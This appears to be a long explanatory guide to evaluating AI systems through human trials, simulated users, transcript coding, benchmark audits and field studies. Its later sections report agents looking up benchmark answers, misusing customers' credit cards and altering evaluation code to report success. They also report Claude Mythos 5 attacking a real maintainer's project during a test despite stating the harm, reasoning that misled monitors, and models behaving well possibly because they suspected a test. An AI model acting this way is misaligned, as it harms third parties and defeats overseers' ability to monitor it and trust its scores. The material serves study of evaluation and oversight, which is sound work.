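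Evidence on the general public is more limited. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care, which relied mainly on people's own accounts of how they used chatbots and what they thought of them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (August 2026) still cites the British trial, which used 2024 models, as recent evidence on patients. It argues that tests of medical AI usually start too late, after somebody has turned a vague worry into a clear case. Its own test checks whether a model asks the key questions first and corrects a patient's unsafe plan.

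The 2024 models named conditions correctly 94.9% of the time from a full description, so a newer model would have little room to improve at that task. Any large gain for patients in identifying conditions would have to come from drawing out their symptoms and presenting one clear recommendation. The models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time, even when they had all the facts, so better medical judgment alone could help with that decision.

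### Experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a different kind of random assignment in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had been contributing to large, well-known open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed real tasks they wanted to do, and METR used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI for each task.

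Assigning tasks instead of people makes a small trial more informative, because each programmer works under both conditions. A trial that gave AI to eight of the 16 could easily have put the fastest programmers in one group. The programmers also forecast how long each task would take, which let the researchers adjust for the difficulty of the tasks. They measured the effect as a percentage change in time:

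S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Across 246 tasks, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval +2% to +39%). Without the adjustment for difficulty, the estimated slowdown would have been 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

No group predicted a slowdown on average. For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the programmers' forecasts imply 76 minutes with it, compared with 61 for economics experts and 62 for machine learning experts. The measured effect implies 119 minutes. After the trial, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them time, and their estimate implies 80 minutes.

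The programmers also reported the hours used for the measured result, so the trial does not simply compare objective data with opinion. Noting how long a task took is fairly easy, but to estimate the speed-up, they had to imagine doing the same task without AI. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how the programmers spent their time. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers found evidence for five of 21 possible causes of the slowdown, including the programmers' deep knowledge of their own projects and the AI's unreliability. The researchers describe this analysis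 as speculative because the sample was too small to test so many explanations.

The result does not apply to programmers in general, because someone new to a project, or starting one from scratch, has much more to gain from AI help. The tools used in the study, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are also long out of date.

### Participants who refuse to work without AI

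METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together completed more than 800 tasks. This time the estimates suggested that AI saved time, but they were too uncertain to rule out no effect. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

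Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, call the results unreliable, mainly because many programmers would not take part if it meant working without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One said they avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

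Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time on half of a programmer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer withholds every task that AI speeds up, the trial will find no effect. Random assignment cannot correct this bias, because the programmer chooses which tasks to submit before they are assigned. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

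The first trial may have had a milder version of the same problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not wanted to risk being assigned "no AI" on tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do alone. If many others did the same, the 19% slowdown is too pessimistic even for early 2025. It would still be a fair estimate for the tasks the programmers were willing to do with or without AI.

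A newer design doesn't require anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

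This comparison measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, not how much AI helps compared with working unaided. That is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to upgrade. But everyone worked on a single task with an easily measured result, and the gain might be quite different on work where success is harder to define.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Benchmarks suggested that language models knew more than experts about some laboratory problems, which raised the fear that they could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that represent stages in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers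 gave them a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and a description of each goal, but no instructions for reaching it.

One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The team preregistered its main outcome, the completion of three core tasks.

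Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks, and the difference was not significant. AI came closest to showing a clear benefit in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The difference on that task just missed statistical significance. It was significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but that comparison loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment provides.

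The trial was much less sensitive than planned because so few people in either group finished the core tasks. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the AI doubled the odds of success.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have tripled it. The upper end of that range is more useful for assessing the danger than the finding of no significant difference.

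Records of participants' activity help explain the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials for another task. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

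### Cost, age and realism

The cost of experiments with people varies widely. Participants' fees in the British medical trial came to less than £3,000. METR's first trial involved roughly 490 hours of programming, which at $150 an hour is about $74,000. The biology trial offered 153 people 156 hours each in a working laboratory, or nearly 24,000 hours in total. The medical trial could include many more participants because each one spent only a short time on an imaginary problem.

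By the time most trials are published, the models they tested are outdated. The medical trial was published sixteen months after its last conversation, though data collection took less than two months. METR published its first trial within weeks of finishing it because it did not wait for a journal. In the biology trial, the treatment changed in the final weeks, when the AI group received GPT-5, which had come out in August 2025.

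A trial's exact percentages go out of date fastest. Its findings about people may last longer, since patients will probably go on leaving out symptoms whichever chatbot they use. But a better model may compensate for this, so a health service would need to test the model it plans to recommend. Bean and colleagues published their scenarios and data, so another team could repeat the trial with a current model. Models may by now have seen those scenarios in training, though, so new scenarios written in the same way would be safer.

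Realistic tasks are harder to standardise. Earlier programming experiments found large benefits from AI, including a 56% speed-up in one where people had to write a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues object that such a task is unlike most programming work and probably similar to much of the models' training data. Their own trial used real tasks, which made it more realistic but let programmers choose which ones to submit. The fixed task in METR's latest pilot removes that choice but is somewhat less realistic.

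The choice of outcome involves a similar compromise. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* points out that a small, immediate result is easier to attribute to the model than a clinically important one, such as a death, which has many other possible causes. The medical trial measured a choice on a screen. Studies in working clinics can follow what patients do next, but they give up some control over other factors.

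### Replacing people with simulated users

Having a second language model play the user, as ImpactBench does, makes large tests cheap. In the medical trial, Bean and colleagues compared simulated patients with real people by having GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time.

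The simulated patients were also much too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Real people varied, and a health service needs to know what share of them would go to the wrong place. The simulated results were only weakly related to real people's results for choosing a course of action, and unrelated for naming conditions.

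*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in customer service. The study used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent helps a customer change a flight or return a purchase. A language model normally simulates the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent and 165 tasks for both.

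The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators were too helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of the people's, and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0%. Simulators also tended to give all their details at once, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return and wait for a question. People complained when the agent got something wrong, while simulators often tried something else without complaining.

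More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, and neither were four models specially trained to imitate people. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues told a simulator about the differences they had found. Some of its behaviour became more human, but it resembled people less overall. The human comparison is also limited because these people were playing a part too, and someone whose own holiday is at stake might be even less patient.

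Simulators can also misrepresent some people more than others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulators matched speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least well. With simulated customers, the agent's scores were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on the hardest ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error.

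The most favourable evidence comes from *SimulatorArena* (2025), which drew on 909 conversations in which people used AI assistants for mathematics tutoring and writing documents. When simulators received a profile of the user's background and writing style, their ratings of the assistants correlated with human ratings at about 0.7. This is high enough to help identify the better assistants, but it does not show that a simulated success rate would match the real one. Students being tutored may also be easier to imitate than patients in pain.

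Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many systems, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. The health service could use this method to narrow ten chatbots to two at little cost. It should be careful about rejecting a chatbot only because it failed with simulated patients on the hardest cases, since simulation may underestimate how well chatbots do on those cases with real patients. The service would still have to run a trial with people to estimate how many real patients would stay at home when they needed an ambulance.

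## Close reading of transcripts and outputs

A trial or benchmark can show that a system failed without showing how. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations from their medical trial to find out. Reading transcripts has become more important with AI agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps, because evaluators usually reduce hundreds of steps to a single pass or fail. The full transcript can show where a failed run went wrong, or that a run passed for a bad reason.

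### Coding a failed run

In qualitative research, coding means attaching labels to passages of text. Suppose the health service is also testing an agent that rebooks appointments. A patient asks to move Tuesday's blood test to the following week, before 10 a.m. because they have to fast. The agent searches the calendar and gets an error message. It searches again and finds a free slot on Thursday at 11:30. It cancels the Tuesday appointment and tries to book the new slot, but gets a message that someone else has just taken it. The agent then tells the patient that the test is on Thursday. An automatic check finds no appointment in the database and marks the run as failed.

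Evaluators decide which runs to read before opening any files. They need a random sample to estimate how often something happens, but they can find the causes of failures faster by reading only failed runs. They can do both if they keep the two sets separate.

They then read a dozen or so transcripts without any categories and note whatever seems to matter, such as "forgot about the fasting" or "cancelled too early". They group these notes into codes and write a definition for each one that a stranger could apply. "Careless" would be a poor code because it fits almost every mistake. A first codebook might look like this:

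| Code | Definition | In this run | Does not count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | The agent acts against a condition that the user set | Choosing 11:30 | The agent says that no early slot exists and asks what to do |
| Premature step | The agent gives something up before securing its replacement | Cancelling Tuesday first | The user asked to cancel in any case |
| False report | The agent tells the user something that contradicts the tool's output | Announcing the Thursday test | The tool's own output was wrong |
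| Tool fault | A tool responds to a valid request with an error or wrong data | The first search | The tool correctly refuses a request |

Two people now code the same transcripts independently and calculate their agreement (with kappa, for example) before discussing their labels. One of them may have labelled the refused booking a tool fault while the other did not, because the slot really had gone. They could settle this by adding the exclusion in the last row of the table, but they would then have to recode the transcripts they had already finished. It is safer to try the final codebook on a fresh batch, because people can easily bend a definition to fit results they have already seen.

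A report on a close reading should include cases that don't fit its main finding. Suppose an agent cancelled the old booking before making the new one in 12 of 40 randomly chosen runs, and the new booking still went through in nine of those 12. The automatic check passed all nine, although the agent had only been lucky. In other runs, the agent may have booked first and still failed, so fixing the order of the steps would not prevent every failure.

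### What a small sample can rule out

Thirty transcripts are often enough to find a common problem. If a failure occurs in one run in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one case. It is much harder to show that a failure is rare. If the true rate is p, the probability that n randomly chosen transcripts contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding nothing:

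p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 transcripts, the upper limit p is 9.5%, so a failure that nobody found could still affect nearly one patient in ten. The limit is about 3% for 100 transcripts and about 1% for 300. Dividing three by the number of transcripts gives nearly the same limits.

The formula assumes random selection and a reader who never overlooks a case. If the reader notices only half of the cases, the limit for 30 transcripts doubles from 9.5% to about 19%. Even a limit of 1% would not be reassuring for a failure as serious as telling a stroke patient to go to bed, and the health service would do better to test for it directly.

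### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

Reviewers can read outputs in the same way as transcripts. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 real programming tasks, taken from two of the projects in its first productivity trial. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task and passed tests written by the projects' own programmers 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none could be merged, meaning accepted into the project's shared version of the code, without substantial extra work.

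The reviewers used five codes:

| Problem | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or inadequate | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The automatic tests caught most code that didn't work, but passing them was only weakly related to whether a submission had other problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed. The original programmers took about 80 minutes to complete a whole task, so the agent's work could still have been useful.

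Only four of the reviewed submissions had passed the tests. None of the four was acceptable, but that result is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%, and a larger study found a rate far above zero. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 problems from open-source Python projects and uses software tests to decide whether a model has solved each one. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers.

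METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68. The models' approval rates were 35 percentage points below their test scores before this correction and 24 points below after it. The correction raises the models' approval rates too much if the maintainers rejected some of the old human code for good reasons, such as standards that have risen since.

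The reasons for rejection also showed progress that a single score would have hidden. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests were now rejected only for poor code quality, which is easier to fix.

METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a change after review. Better instructions alone might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study is stronger evidence about what a test score means than about what current models can do.

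In October 2026 the coding company Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. METR had to collect this judgment by hand, and FrontierCode turns it into a repeatable score. That score also becomes a target for developers, so people will still need to read some of the code that scores well.

### Tests that reject correct answers

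SWE-bench Verified had errors in the other direction too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

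Most often, the tests required details that a programmer had no reason to choose. In one problem, the task was to make a diagram tool take account of a certain kind of annotation in the code. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution with a differently named function failed. Other tests covered more than the task described. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the models mentioned only one.

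OpenAI picked problems on which its model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the remaining 362 problems were all sound, about 16% of the total would be faulty, and a model with no inside knowledge could hardly score above 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models did have information that the problem descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from later versions of the software. Without that passage, the solution would have counted as an ordinary success.

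OpenAI's result may not conflict with a smaller check by METR, even though METR's maintainers reviewed failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. One case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The samples also differed, because a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve OpenAI's problems, while METR's sample included ordinary mistakes by weaker models. In addition, METR's maintainers could reject working code for its style.

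These findings mean that a SWE-bench Verified score can be too low because the tests reject some correct solutions, and too high because of memorised answers and code that nobody would merge. The errors may partly cancel out, but not necessarily equally for every model. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### What agents' logs revealed

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Sayash Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They used language models to help search the agents' transcripts, which programmers usually call logs, for odd behaviour. Some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets, instead of solving the task. In flight-booking tasks, some agents had misused customers' credit cards.

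Looking up answers makes a score too high, so an evaluator who finds it can exclude the run or block the website. Misusing a credit card is harmful whatever the score, and an airline choosing an agent would want to know how often it happened even if every customer ended up on the right flight.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) collects similar cases from public logs and earlier research. In some, agents found the answers to cybersecurity challenges in blog posts or changed the evaluation code so that it would report success. Logs can also show that a score understates a model's ability. For example, when a benchmark cuts off runs after a fixed time, an agent that was close to finishing may score much lower than a slightly more efficient one.

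Errors can go unnoticed even when the logs are public. Kapoor and colleagues released all their logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), and used standard software to avoid common bugs. Their general-purpose agent still appeared to do much worse on the airline part of τ-bench than software written specially for the benchmark. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) traces this gap to an error in the evaluation pipeline. The gap would have misled readers of the leaderboard about general-purpose agents.

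### Replaying a case to test an explanation

A transcript can suggest why a model did something, but the explanation may be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested one such explanation after a serious incident in July 2026. AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, and the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

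In the transcript, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". This suggested that it had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise. If so, clearer information that they were real should have stopped it from targeting them.

To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues returned to the point just before the model submitted its code (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Long tasks exceed what a model can process at once, so the software running the agent periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person and the internet was real. They then let the model continue, with another model imitating the internet so that nobody could be harmed. Separately, they asked the model directly about the situation.

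With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section saying "DO NOT ATTACK", it kept attacking in only three of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition made far more difference than facts about who would be harmed, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the behaviour.

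Järviniemi and colleagues think that the model engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", accepting whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. To support this, they compiled a codebook of 15 bad arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, for example, Mythos 5 cited a project file with instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such a file. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so they probably don't come from a lack of ability.

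This part of the case is weaker than the replay. The readers knew that the maintainer was real, and people are less likely to notice a bad argument for a conclusion they know to be true. The result also depended on how the questions were worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked even though they answered that attacking would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the researchers saw a clear mismatch between answers and actions in only three. The researchers suspect that the models' training is the underlying cause, but they had little information about it.

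A larger test used 100 invented scenarios to check whether the behaviour was a one-off accident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did, but their reasoning for holding back differed. Opus 5.5's was mostly that an attack would be harmful or against the rules, while GPT-5.5's was mostly about practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse where attacking is easier, a risk that the scores alone don't show.

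Even that comparison depends on taking the models' written reasoning at face value. The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their behaviour was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models had improved or had behaved well because they suspected a test.

### Using models to read transcripts

No team can read millions of transcripts, so evaluators increasingly have models do it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests where a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. While gathering transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

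Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding them again is a useful check, but four known cases are too few to show what share of unknown ones the search would catch. The search would also miss any incident that left none of the signs the first scan looked for, because Claude would not have reviewed that transcript.

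The original mistake was in choosing which transcripts to read. Better judgment by the reader would not have helped, because the reader never received the missing ones. A random sample of the transcripts a search leaves out can reveal this kind of error, although the sample may need to be very large if incidents are rare.

Models used to read transcripts can also be misled by a poor justification. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic found its monitoring system would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in one of the company's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A possible precaution is to have another reader judge the actions with the reasoning removed.

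### Using models to audit benchmarks

Models can also look for faults in benchmarks by comparing a task's instructions, stored solution and scoring program. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 faults in a benchmark of scientific data analysis that had been through several rounds of expert review. The benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one task, the instructions asked for a list of drugs in chemical notation, but the scoring program looked for the drugs' names. A reviewer who checked each part separately might have missed the mismatch. Auditing 50 complex biology tasks with five models cost less than $15.

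*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The AI auditor reported a major fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, but 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety. The health service would be wise to have someone inspect a sample of questions from any medical benchmark before relying on it.

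These rates depend on the auditor's accuracy, which evaluators check by measuring precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real. Wang and colleagues examined 56 of the reported major faults by hand and fully confirmed 73%, or 91% if partly correct reports count. Recall is the share of real faults that the auditor finds. The auditor exactly identified 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2, had independently fixed. False alarms inflate the 25.7% figure, while missed faults lower it.

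Auditors seem to find more faults when they have more evidence and when several work together. Wang and colleagues' auditor found more major faults when it could read transcripts of agents attempting the tasks, because some problems appear only when the software runs. Experts had found 24 faults in a set of biology tasks. One model working alone exactly matched 13 of them, while Tu and colleagues' five models together matched 20. However, a larger group of auditors can produce more false alarms for experts to check.

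OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares AI and human auditors on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark the company had recommended as a replacement. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. Investigating agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while panels of five engineers judged 249 broken. The biggest difference was over tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which the engineers saw as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. This fault may be easier to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong when an incomplete solution passes.

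OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Models had already reached 80.3% on the benchmark, so some of the broken tasks can still be solved. Both groups of auditors reviewed only tasks that the filter had selected, so they could not catch any that it had missed.

The company revised its codebook between the two audits. It renamed "wide tests", which check for things the description never mentions, "underspecified prompts", placing the fault in the instructions instead of the tests. It also added codes for misleading prompts and for tests that check too little. Because the company changed both the codes and how it selected tasks, the 59.4% and the 30% do not show that one benchmark was better than the other.

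### The charge of cherry-picking

A reader may reasonably suspect that researchers quoted the most striking passages and left out the dull ones. Researchers can legitimately choose a case because it is severe, just as an accident investigation has to start with the accident, but people go wrong when they treat such a case as typical.

A single transcript doesn't show how often a behavior occurs, and the easiest protection against misjudging this is to report the total number of runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the permitted limits in nine of AISI's 43 runs. Anthropic studied the most serious transcript in depth and also examined the other eight.

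Researchers can also say how they chose each excerpt. Järviniemi and colleagues label most of the passages in their figures as cherry-picked for clarity from a few random examples. For their catalogue of bad arguments, they instead chose examples at random from the answers that a model had flagged for each argument. Weak examples in that catalogue let readers judge how loosely the model flagged answers.

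Letting others read the transcripts is a stronger safeguard, because they can look for passages that contradict the published account. AISI let a few Anthropic researchers read the full transcripts and is sharing them with METR for an independent review. Anthropic had an interest in how its model appeared, so METR's review will be the more valuable check.

Publishing everything, as Kapoor and colleagues did, allows the widest scrutiny but isn't always possible. Logs can contain a benchmark's answers, which may end up in later models' training data. A health service could not publish its patients' conversations, but it could let an outside researcher draw a random sample and code it on the service's own computers.

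## Observation and interviews where AI is used

A transcript can show that a chatbot told a patient to see a nurse, but not that the nurse was too busy to read the chatbot's summary. To learn such things, researchers go where people use the system, watch them work and talk to them. Anthropologists, who developed the method, call a long study of this kind an ethnography.

### What an observer does on site

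Suppose the health service tries its chatbot in one clinic. Patients are supposed to describe their symptoms to the chatbot in the waiting room, and the nurse is supposed to read the chatbot's summary before calling them in. An observer might spend two days a week there for several months, noting who does what and how long it takes. She might see the receptionist typing for patients who have forgotten their glasses, and the nurse opening the summaries only at the end of the day, to clear them from a list. Someone who saw only the software's records might conclude that the patients had typed everything and that the nurse had used every summary.

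Interviews help explain what the observer has seen. A nurse may ignore AI summaries of her patients' records because she distrusts them or because they take too long to load, and the two problems need different solutions. Most interviewers work from a list of topics but also follow up on others that arise. Asking the nurse what she did with the last patient's summary is better than asking whether the summaries save time. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and a nurse could easily make the same mistake.

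Observers also need to visit more than once. Staff may try a new tool eagerly in the first week and drop it by the third month, or find unplanned ways to work around its faults. They also get used to the observer and start working as they normally do.

Researchers often stop interviewing when they reach saturation, the point at which new interviews no longer add themes. This rule is reasonable for common experiences but less reliable for rare ones. A dozen interviews, like a small sample of transcripts, can easily miss a problem that affects one employee in ten. Saturation also depends on who is interviewed. Interviews with day-shift nurses may reach it without anyone mentioning that the chatbot is useless at night, when no doctor is there to act on its advice.

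In good field studies, researchers also account for their own influence on the findings, a practice called reflexivity. A nurse who thinks the observer reports to her manager will probably follow the official procedure more closely. An observer who helped to design the chatbot may take a complaint about it as a sign that the nurse needs more training. Readers can judge the findings better if they know who paid for the study, what the researchers expected and how they introduced themselves to the staff, though disclosing these influences doesn't remove them.

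### An eye-disease detector in Thai clinics

An early field study of medical AI took place in Thailand, which had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. It examined a Google system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reported that the system could detect signs of the disease with more than 90% accuracy and in principle return a result within ten minutes.

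*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examined how nurses at 11 clinics used a deep learning system for eye screening. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited the clinics to watch screenings and interview the nurses.

Beede and colleagues also recorded how screening had worked before the AI. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and usually emailed normal-looking images to an eye specialist in batches covering several weeks. The answers typically took another week or two. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking images by instant message, hoping for a quicker reply. Several nurses felt that doctors dismissed their readings of the images ("They don't believe us", one said), and they wanted the AI's results to back them up. A test of accuracy would not have revealed that use for the system.

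In the clinics, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its designers had set it to reject poor photographs so that it would not give unreliable results, but nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in a rejected image, and some lost time retaking or editing it. Each image also had to be uploaded, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and that her clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

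The system remained accurate outside the laboratory. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured its performance at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. It was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease and caught 91.4% of the cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the same images. But a system can be accurate on the images it accepts and still send many people on an unnecessary journey because it rejected theirs.

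The observations led to a change during the study. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the team had specialists review the rejected images alongside the patients' medical records instead of automatically referring all those patients, which spared some of them the trip. Because the researchers altered the procedure they were studying, their account does not describe what would have happened if Google had installed the system without intervening further.

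Google was studying its own product, so the favourable findings deserve a little scepticism. These include Beede's remark about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was now "unstoppable". The unflattering findings are more believable, because a company has little to gain from exaggerating how often its system turns patients away.

### More work at a technology company

*AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026) reports a more recent field study of office workers using generative AI. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed people in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and carried out more than 40 in-depth interviews with staff in engineering, product, design, research and operations.

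They found that employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Ye described three patterns in an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's business school. People took on tasks that a colleague would once have done or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings or in the evening, so work filled what had been breaks. And they kept several tasks going at once, for example by letting an AI agent run in the background during a meeting.

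Ye was most surprised that people gave two different accounts of the same work. When they talked about particular moments of prompting and experimenting, they described momentum and feeling able to do more. When they looked back on their work as a whole, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. A survey with a single question about satisfaction could have recorded either feeling, depending on its wording.

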